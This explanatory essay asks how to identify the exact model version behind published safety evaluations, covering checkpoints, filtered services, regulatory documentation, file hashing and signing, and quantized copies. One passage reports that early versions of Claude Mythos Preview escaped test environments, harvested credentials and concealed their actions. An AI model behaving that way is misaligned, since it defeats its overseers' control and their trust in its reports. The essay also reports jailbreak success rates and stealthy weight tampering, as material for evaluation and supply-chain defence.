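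In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that the card was "largely not testing o1". He also found many of the dangerous-capability scores too low to take seriously, even for a weaker checkpoint, and blamed a failure to draw out what the model could do. METR's results, which he presumed came from the final o1, worried him more. If he was right about the low scores, identifying the checkpoint more clearly would not have fixed them.

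OpenAI's argument is more convincing for knowledge than for behaviour. A model's knowledge of virology comes largely from its early training, and some extra practice with formats probably adds little, but behaviour can change much more. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions of that model escaped from test environments, harvested credentials and deliberately covered up what they had done. The final version did these things far less. Testing an early snapshot of Mythos Preview would therefore have overstated the risk, whereas Mowshowitz complained that the tests of o1 understated it.

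METR also tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos Preview. The snapshot rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning task, according to *METR*, a page of the same summary. The released model could probably do about as well, but METR did not measure that.

Developers also sometimes apply results from one setting to another. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for the "pro" version of GPT-5, which used the same model with more parallel computation, because it considered the existing results strong proxies. Reusing results this way is riskier for tests of ability than for tests of refusal, since extra computation can raise scores, as it did for o3 on the ARC puzzles.

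A developer could support such judgments by running a sample of the tests on both versions. The sample has to be fairly large. If each version answers 200 independently chosen questions and scores about 50%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points, so only a change of about 10 points would stand out clearly from chance. Giving both versions the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise.

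### Testing the weights or the whole service

Even when the checkpoint is the same, a safety result depends on whether the developer tested the weights alone or the service it sells. DeepSeek published safety results for both with R1. Its official service checks each user message against a list of risky keywords. If a message matches, the service sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety rules, and uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the conversation.

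DeepSeek's researchers wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) drawn from a collection of 2,232. The last column below is 100% minus the two published rates.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
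|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The filter replaced most of the unsafe answers, and some safe ones, with refusals. Without it, R1 had the highest unsafe rate under jailbreaks of the six models tested, far above the 36.4% of unfiltered DeepSeek-V3. With it, R1 had a lower unsafe rate than o1 (12.1%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.2%). The figures for other companies' models include the effect of any external safeguards those companies use, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for R1's weights alone.

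Someone who downloads only the weights should use the results in the rows without the filter, not the 4.3% figure. Even those results apply only if they run the model much as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek advises anyone offering R1 as a service to add a similar filter, and its paper includes the prompt it gives to V3. A host that follows this advice still has to test its own setup, because its keyword list or reviewing model may differ from DeepSeek's.

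The size of the gap also depends on what a test counts as unsafe. On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 scored 35% without the filter and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this test to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are less serious than questions about weapons.

OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the service's safeguards, to check that the model itself behaved acceptably. It tested answers to users under 18 with the protections on. For one set of office tasks, it published results both with and without the "confirmation policy" that users get by default, which is a set of instructions on when the model should ask before acting. Adding the policy reduced the rate of harmful side effects from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy,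 but less than three times with it.

A service may even answer with a second model, as Claude Fable 5's did for flagged requests. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, while the API returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators had to choose between scoring Fable alone and scoring the service with its refusals and fallbacks. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, those attacks are not evidence about Fable's weights.

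### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply and includes a standard form for the documentation. A separate chapter covers safety duties for the most capable models.

The form, which the compliance company Dastra reproduces, has an entry for the model's "unique identifier", such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and for the names of its public versions. Under "Model authenticity", developers need to enter evidence of where the model came from, but only "where available". This can be "a secure hash if binaries are distributed, or the URL endpoint" for a service. Unlike a hash, which identifies a specific file, a URL doesn't show which model is running at that address.

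According to the tick boxes in a copy from IBF Solutions, another compliance company, the authenticity evidence goes to regulators but not to businesses that build products on the model, though those businesses do get the name and list of versions. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, in ETO AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, requires signatories to "update the Model Documentation to reflect relevant changes", including for updated versions. The chapter exempts models under qualifying free and open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk. Many open-weight developers may therefore not have to supply a hash, even though they could do so most easily.

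These entries identify the model on the market, so a developer could complete them accurately without revealing that its safety results came from an earlier snapshot.

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to a California Legislature analysis. The law firm Mayer Brown says the report is due before or at the same time as the release. Another firm, ZwillGen, lists the report's basic contents, including the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. None of these identifies a checkpoint, although different release dates would suggest different versions.

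Much then depends on what counts as "substantially modified". OpenAI described the last changes to o1 as incremental, and a developer could say the same of many updates. It is also unclear whether a new filter around unchanged weights counts as a modification of the *model*, even though DeepSeek's filter changed the rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks twentyfold.

### What an adequate identification would contain

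*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it because developers' reports often give outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares those criteria with three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

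Identifying the tested version would take much less space. For Heron, the invented 70-billion-weight model, a developer might write:

- **Checkpoint:** heron-70b, saved on 14 March, with a hash for each weight, tokenizer and template file.
- **Relation to the release:** All results come from the released weights except the biology tests, which used a helpful-only version trained from the 2 March checkpoint. The developer reran 400 questions on both checkpoints and gives both scores.
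- **Settings:** 16-bit weights, temperature 0.6, the engine and its version number, the full system prompt, and the tools and reasoning level for each test.
- **Safeguards:** Heron refused 91% of dangerous requests without the hosted filter and 98% with it. No other model answered any request.
- **Corrections:** A dated log keeps the old figures beside the new ones.

A developer that keeps its weights private could publish nearly all of this too. Outsiders would have no file to compare with the hash, but an auditor or regulator with access to the stored weights could tell if the developer later substituted another checkpoint.

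## What does checking a file's hash or signature prove?

If a developer published a hash for every file it tested, downloaders could check exactly whether they had the same files, without statistics or special access. In practice, downloaders usually get hashes from the page that hosts the files. A match with those hashes shows that the download is intact, but not that the files produced any published score.

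### How a downloader checks a model

The standard hash function, SHA-256, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. The fastest known way to make a different file that matches a given hash is to guess, which would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. A computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can hash the 140 gigabytes of Heron, the invented model from earlier, in under five minutes.

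Take a toy model made of two files, each holding one character with no line break after it:

| File | Contents | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| weights.txt, as published | 2 | d4735e3a |
| weights.txt, with one bit changed | 3 | 4e074085 |
| template.txt | a | ca978112 |

Computers store the character 2 as 00110010 and 3 as 00110011, so the two versions of the weights differ in a single bit. Their hashes differ in 130 of 256 bits. A downloader who sees the second hash can tell that the file has changed, but not by how much.

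The publisher lists both files and their hashes in a manifest, $M$, and signs it:

$$M = \{(\text{weights.txt}, H(w)),\ (\text{template.txt}, H(t))\}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}(M)$$

Here $w$ and $t$ are the contents of the files, $H$ is SHA-256, and $k$ is a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature $\sigma$ belongs to $M$. The downloader then takes four steps:

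1. Compute the hash of each downloaded file.
2. Compare the results with the manifest, and look for missing or extra files.
3. Check the signature on the manifest with the public key.
4. Check that the key belongs to the expected publisher.

If someone changes the 2 to a 3, step 2 fails and shows which file is wrong. If they also edit the manifest to match, step 3 fails. If they then sign the edited manifest with a different key, step 3 passes and only step 4 can detect the fraud.

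An unsigned list of hashes is only as trustworthy as the place that holds it. The checking code in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its models, looks for a list called "checklist.chk" in the model's own folder, so anyone who can replace the weights there can replace the list too. The check is good enough to catch a damaged download, but it uses MD5, an older hash function for which attackers can make two different files with the same hash. A comment in the code marks this use of MD5 as "not for security purposes".

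Step 4 is awkward because the downloader needs a way to find out which key is the publisher's. The open-source project Sigstore ties signatures to login identities instead of long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the training software proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher uploads proof of the log entry with the model. The downloader tells the checking tool which identity to expect, and the check still works after the certificate expires.

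Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) identifies the log as Rekor. Its entries form a Merkle tree, which software builds by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash remains. Proving that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The log doesn't stop a rogue employee from signing a model in the company's name, but the company can notice the unauthorised signature if someone there monitors the log.

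### Downloading by name and by commit

Many developers release open models through Hugging Face, which stores each model in a Git repository, a folder with a record of its changes. Each saved state of the folder, called a commit, has a 40-character identifier computed with the older SHA-1 function. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the platform identifies small files by SHA-1 and large ones by SHA-256.

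Git stores only a short pointer to each large file. OmniGenBench's *Model & Dataset Downloading* gives an example pointer, which contains the file's SHA-256 hash and size. Because the commit identifier depends on these pointers, a full identifier specifies the exact weights as well as the template and settings. However, the identifier is a SHA-1 hash, and in 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher could in principle prepare two versions that share an identifier. Giving the SHA-256 hash of each weight file as well would guard against this.

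A name such as "main" is a label that the repository's owner can move from one commit to the next. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that a download takes the latest commit on "main" unless the user asks for another. Two people who run the same command a week apart can therefore get different files. A user can avoid this by adding a specific commit's identifier to the request. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* specifies the full-length identifier, not the seven-character short form.

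The security checker Bandit warns programmers about unpinned downloads. Its *B615* check lists a bare model name, the branch "main" and even a version tag such as "v1.0.0" as unsafe, because an attacker could point an existing branch or tag to different files.

Pinning a version also preserves its faults. Anyone who pinned Kimi K2 before Moonshot corrected its template kept the faulty one. vLLM therefore recommends versions with templates newer than two commits, whose full hashes it gives. The changes vLLM describes were to the template and tokenizer settings, so checking only the weight files would not have revealed the correction. The template and tokenizer files are tiny compared with the weights, but they need hashing just as much.

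Hugging Face also has a command, `hf cache verify`, that checks files already on disk. It lists the files in the online repository, then computes and compares checksums (Hugging Face, 2025). Users can make it fail if there are missing or extra files. The command catches a damaged or altered local copy, but if someone has replaced the files online and the user checks against "main", the replacements will pass.

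### Impersonated and re-registered repositories

A model's name on Hugging Face starts with its owner's account name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an owner deletes its account, anyone can register that account name and upload other files under it.

The two researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose owners no longer had Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and used it to upload a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model from the catalogue, the code gave them access to the environment running it. The green check mark that Vertex AI puts beside such models means only that Google has verified that they can be deployed.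 After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

A model's name can also pass to a new owner without interrupting downloads. If a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same code downloads the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

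Pinning a commit would stop both kinds of takeover. An attacker who owns the name still can't assign different files to the old commit identifier, so a request for that commit either fails or returns the original files. A signature would also work if the original owner had signed the model and the user checked the signature against that owner's identity.

Pinning does not help someone who starts from the wrong repository. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real model card. It reached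 first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that fitted one of two patterns for automatically generated names.

The fake description included instructions to run `loader.py`. On Windows, this program fetched software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started the theft was named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`. It disabled a security check on internet connections, downloaded a command and ran it. A user watching the program run might have mistaken this function for a hash check.

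Comparing the files with a manifest from OpenAI would have shown that `loader.py` had been added. Checking only the weights would not have been enough, because the fake could have included exact copies of them and still stolen passwords. A signature check would have helped only if OpenAI had signed the real release and the user had required the signature to be OpenAI's, since the attacker could have signed the fake under another name.

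### Who signs models in late 2026

The main format for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and the format in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and even datasets under one signature. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, with a company certificate, or with a bare key. With a bare key, the user has to find out independently whose key it is.

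NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to offer signing. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF format, says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it, but doesn't say how many models on either hub are signed.

The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a copy of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained but NVIDIA signed. Its version tag, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", suggests that someone repaired the way this copy handles tools. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not whether they match Meta's release or whether Meta's published scores apply to them. Liu and Tsai raise the same problem for quantized copies, where someone who ships a tampered copy can sign it as validly as an honest publisher can.

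Two other projects record more of a model's history. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before. The records cover, in order, the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployed service and each answer. The chain has no record for an evaluation. Its hash of the weights also leaves out the chat template, so a host could change the template without breaking the chain. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has one author and was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

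CycloneDX is a format for listing the components of a software product, including machine-learning models. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) is the official standard for version 1.7. The format has a place for test results. Its sample entry gives a word error rate of 3.2% for version 2.0 of an invented speech model, but includes no hash of the model's files. Someone could replace the files but keep the name and version number, and the entry would still look correct.

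| Format or proposal | What it links together | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | All of a model's files and the signer's key or identity | NVIDIA uses it for every model it publishes in NGC |
| Sigstore | A signature, a login identity and an entry in a public log | Its developers recommend it as the default way to sign models |
| Sharif's draft | Training data, weights, quantized copy, service and answers | A working document by one author |
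| CycloneDX | A model's name and version, its ancestors, datasets and test results | Ecma adopted version 1.7 as a standard in December 2025 |

### The hash missing from evaluation reports

Let $D$ be the file a user downloads, $F$ the file the developer published and $E$ the file the developer tested. An ordinary hash check establishes that

$$H(D) = H(F)$$

and therefore, for all practical purposes, that $D = F$. The published scores apply to the download only if $F = E$ as well. A user can check that only if the developer publishes $H(E)$ with the scores.

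Signatures on the files would not have exposed the mismatches in Llama 4 Maverick or Reflection 70B. Meta published the Maverick files and Shumer published the faulty Reflection upload, so both could have carried valid signatures. A hash of the evaluated files, published with the benchmark scores, would have been more useful. If Meta had published one for the experimental Maverick, users could have seen within minutes that it matched none of the files they could download. If Shumer had published one in September 2024, outsiders could have checked whether the files released in October were the ones that produced the original results.

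None of the developers' model and system cards discussed earlier includes such a hash. vLLM's account of its Kimi K2 tests comes closer, since it gives the full commit identifier of the files and the engine's version number. A reader can request exactly those files, including the template that caused the trouble. But the post gives no such identifier for Moonshot's own service, whose results the engineer was trying to match.

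Security companies already publish hashes of what they test. HiddenLayer's report on the fake Privacy Filter gives the SHA-256 hashes of six malicious files, so a user can check whether a suspicious `loader.py` is one that HiddenLayer examined. An AI developer could do the same for a whole model by publishing one hash of its manifest, because changing any hash listed in the manifest would change the manifest's own hash. The developer could also put the evaluation report in the model's folder before signing, so that one signature would cover both the files and the scores.

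OpenSSF may eventually offer a more convenient place for this information. Maruseac and colleagues, working with the Coalition for Secure AI, which published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), plan to add details such as the model version, training data and hardware to the signed record. Their examples don't include evaluation results.

A published hash is only the developer's claim about which files it tested. If the weights and test questions are public, outsiders can rerun the test on those files and check whether they get the reported scores. They can't do this for tests that the developer keeps private, but a regulator or former employee could still contradict a false hash because it is a specific claim.

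A mismatch may also have an innocent cause. A developer might test a model in its own internal format and convert it for release, which changes the file hashes. The method in Sharif's draft handles this better than ordinary file hashing because it hashes the weights in a fixed order, whatever file they came from. The developer could avoid the problem by running its final tests on the files it is about to release.

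## Is a quantized copy still the model that was evaluated?

Quantization changes a model's weights, so a user can't match a quantized copy to the developer's files by comparing hashes. The user has to find out how the copy was made or test how it behaves.

### Rounding four weights by hand

llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary computers, produces the GGUF files described earlier, with their blocks, scales and whole-number codes. In its simplest 4-bit scheme, Q4_0, a block has 32 weights, as Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* With a scale $s$ for the block, each weight $w_i$ gets a code $q_i$ between −8 and 7 and comes back as $\hat{w}_i$:

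$$q_i = \mathrm{round}(w_i / s), \qquad \hat{w}_i = s\,q_i$$

If the largest weight in a block of four is 0.70, a scale of $s = 0.70/7 = 0.1$ gives that weight the code 7.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

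The errors are permanent because the file no longer contains the original weights. One large weight also makes the rounding coarser for the rest of its block, so smaller blocks limit how many weights are affected. If the first weight were 1.40, for example, the scale would double to 0.2 and −0.33 would be rounded to −0.40.

Fewer bits mean bigger steps between the values a weight can take. If $a$ is the largest weight in a block and $b$ the number of bits, the step is about $\Delta = 2a/(2^b - 1)$ and the typical error about $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$. With $a = 0.70$, the typical error is about 0.0016 at 8 bits, 0.027 at 4 bits and 0.058 at 3 bits, so each bit removed roughly doubles the error.

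The newer "K" formats search for a good scale instead of calculating it from the largest weight. In the example, a scale of 0.115 restores the first weight as 0.69 but lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.0029 to about 0.0020. The search can also use an importance matrix, which holds the calibration statistics mentioned earlier, collected by running the model on sample text. If an error in the first weight counted 100 times as much as the others, 0.1 would be the better scale again. Two people can therefore make different files from the same weights at the same number of bits.

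A label such as Q4_K_M means that most weights are stored at 4 bits and some at more. Including the scales, the file takes roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per weight.

### Who makes the copies

Most people who run models at home don't have enough memory for the original files. Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Some users never choose a precision, because Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, downloads Q4_K_M copies of Llama 3.2 3B and several other models by default. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, counted more than 200,000 GGUF builds on Hugging Face and knew of no standard model card that lists the quantized copies' scores beside the original's.

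Many downloads go through these intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 16.4% compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. For one smaller family of models, *Darwin Family* (2026) reports about 33,000 downloads of the official files and 63,600 of copies from other accounts.

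### Rebuilding a file to check it

Software engineers have a way to check a program that somebody else compiled: they compile the published source code again and see whether they get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai investigated whether this works for quantized models. They write a quantized file $Q$ as the result of a transformation $\mathcal{T}$:

$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, \theta, C, M;\ E)$$

The quantized file depends on the full-precision weights $W$, the recipe $\theta$, the importance matrix $C$, the metadata $M$ (including the tokenizer and template), and the build environment $E$ (including the version of the quantizing program). $B$ is 0 if every permitted environment produces the same bytes and 1 if any two differ. A checker can rebuild the file once and compare hashes when $B = 0$, but when $B = 1$ a mismatch could come from tampering or just from a different compiler.

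As with NVIDIA's copy of Llama, signing $Q$ proves where the file came from, but not that it is a faithful copy of $W$. To confirm that, someone has to repeat the quantization.

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no GGUF weight file, and examined one representative file from each of the remaining 198. None of the files came with enough recorded information to rebuild it bit for bit.

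The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the build environment. Nineteen model cards list the llama.cpp release, but none lists the compiler or processor type. The other ingredients are easier to find. The full-precision weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 repositories, although for some fine-tuned models in that count, only the parent's weights were public. Of these repositories, 111 supply a full-precision GGUF file themselves. The census therefore measures poor record-keeping, and it may still be possible to rebuild many of the files.

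Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce one Q4_K_M file and one 8-bit Q8_0 file from each of four repositories, all from a publisher that discloses more than most. Following the model cards, they reproduced none of the four Q4_K_M files and only one of the four Q8_0 files.

Two settings were missing. One was the precision of each tensor (a table of weights in the model). The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M preset does. The file's header lists these choices, but the model card does not.

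The other was whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding the product to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Differences like this change the chosen scales from one platform to another. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors matched when Liu and Tsai rebuilt the Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, on an ARM computer.

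| Compiler setting | Standard preset | Publisher's precision for each tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing on (the default on ARM) | 140 | 193 |
| Fusing off | 260 | 335 |

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most PCs, and five matched on ARM. The file that failed on both came from an older llama.cpp release, whose arithmetic depends on the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced that file. The other two failures on ARM were harmless because the only differences were in one tensor of each file, where all-zero blocks had different codes that stood for the same numbers.

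A checker also needs the publisher's own importance matrix. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors.

Turning fusing off would make quantization deterministic, so checkers would not have to guess how the compiler behaved. A proposal to turn it off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. Publishers would still need to disclose the program version, the recipe and the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai want whoever quantizes a model to sign a list of all the inputs. Independent parties would then rebuild the quantized model and post their results in a public log, so that users could rely on the check without repeating it.

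Accepting a file that is only close to the rebuilt one would be risky. The differences that compilers introduce are mostly tiny, and simple statistics can distinguish them from widespread random tampering. But about two million small changes scattered through a model of 1.5 billion weights could pass as compiler differences, and a targeted change can be far smaller. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the weights for a single token so that a model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics flagged the file.

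Checking a random sample of blocks saves work, but only when an honest rebuild always gives the same bytes. If someone has altered 0.1% of the blocks, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so 0.1% of them is 27,000 blocks. If only 100 blocks were altered, the checker would need to examine about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one were altered, the checker would need to examine 95% of the file for the same chance.

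Someone can prepare weights that behave differently once quantized. Even a full rebuild of the quantized file does not detect this, because the quantization was done correctly and the rebuilt file matches.

### Exact rebuilds that do not work

A quantized file can be useless even if it matches its recipe perfectly. In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library for *Broken on Arrival*. For 15 model lines, these included every build that could write code, followed instructions, had a stated precision and took up no more than 8 gigabytes. Patodiya also tested 22 popular files from volunteers on Hugging Face.

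Patodiya first had each model write 15 short Python functions. A file was suspect if it solved at most two but high-precision copies of the same model typically solved eight or more. Patodiya then ran the suspect files on all 164 tasks in the full test, HumanEval+.

Seven of Ollama's files failed. Six solved no tasks and the seventh solved six. All were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion weights, and they made up 15% of the library's 48 such files. They ran at normal speed and produced text, so a user might not have noticed the failure at first. Asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one produced a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code.

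Patodiya tested a sample of 66 files that had passed and found none that failed this badly. The count of seven is still a minimum, because the comparison with high-precision copies could not single out any copy of one small DeepSeek coding model. All of its copies did poorly, including the 16-bit one.

To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights. Every tensor matched, although for one file Patodiya had to restore a precision setting that newer llama.cpp releases no longer use. Nobody had corrupted or tampered with these files. Whoever made them had quantized the models without an importance matrix, which made a large difference for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B:

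| Format | Ollama's file, tasks solved of 164 | Copies made with an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 104–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 77–86 |

Ollama's 4-bit copy of the model solved 132 tasks. An importance matrix also partly repaired the fifth rebuilt file, a copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. But Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, half the size, still worked when quantized without the matrix, so a user can't tell from the quantization recipe alone whether a copy will work.

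The first version of Patodiya's study wrongly attributed the problem to defective conversions. It compared Ollama's files with another publisher's copies, which were made with an importance matrix, so the difference came from the quantization recipe and not from damage. Functional tests can show that a file is bad, but only rebuilding it with the same recipe can show whether the file or the recipe is at fault.

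Qwen, the developer, publishes its own Q3_K_M copy of the 3-billion-weight model, which solved 125 tasks. Two files with the same model name and format label therefore scored 0 and 125. Calibration may not explain the whole gap, since Qwen's file also stores one part of the model separately.

Some low scores came from a missing chat template rather than from the weights. Two volunteer-made copies of a larger DeepSeek coding model had no template, so the engine used a generic one. With the correct template, their scores rose from 16 to 98 and from 18 to 101.

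Patodiya's first test takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card. Ollama was still distributing the five rebuilt files, unchanged, in October 2026.

### Benchmark scores and refusals by bit width

Outright failures are rare, and most copies differ from the original in less obvious ways. Kurt made 13 quantized copies of Llama 3.1 8B and ran each on five benchmarks. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often quantized copies of six models, none larger than the 7-billion-parameter class, refused harmful requests. The table includes AWQ and GPTQ, two other 4-bit methods that Kadadekar tested, which use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights.

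| Format | Average score of Llama 3.1 8B (Kurt) | Largest change in any model's refusal rate (Kadadekar) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 69.47 | – |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 69.41 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 69.23 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 69.36 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 69.15 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 65.49 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | Not tested | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4-bit) | Not tested | 56.8 points |
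| GPTQ (4-bit) | Not tested | 51.4 points |

Quantization down to 4 bits changes benchmark scores by about as much as chance variation does. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the original scored 77.6% and the Q4_K_M copy 77.4%, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 3-bit Q3_K_S copy scored 68.3%, a real loss.

Average scores can hide damage to particular abilities. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak tested copies of 27 model builds on 429 rare English words. At the lowest precision, usually Q2_K, models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of their previously correct definitions. The 16-bit version of one small IBM model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its Q2_K copy responded that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still used it in the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Q4_K_M copies of models with at least a billion weights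 showed no such losses.

Good benchmark results are weak evidence that a quantized copy still refuses what the original refused. In nine of the 45 quantized copies that Kadadekar tested, a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 68 points by one measure of refusal, in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. (The table uses a different measure, with a language model as judge.) *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions better than the other models tested, but its refusals fell the most, by 17.8%.

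Quantization doesn't always weaken refusals, though. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their default 4-bit copies. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and its copy 24.2%. The original Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts and its copy with 34.8%. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

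Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, shifted behaviour in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Kaya also reversed the sign of every error. In the worked example, −0.33 would become −0.36 instead of −0.30. This appeared to push behaviour the other way, although neither reversed shift was statistically significant by itself. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors in each file. With errors half as large, Llama's compliance still fell by 5.8 points, even though the usual measure of text prediction barely changed.

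This may explain why studies disagree even about the same model and method. Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often, while Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ copy of the same model. The two studies also used different prompts. A user can infer little from either result about another copy made by someone else.

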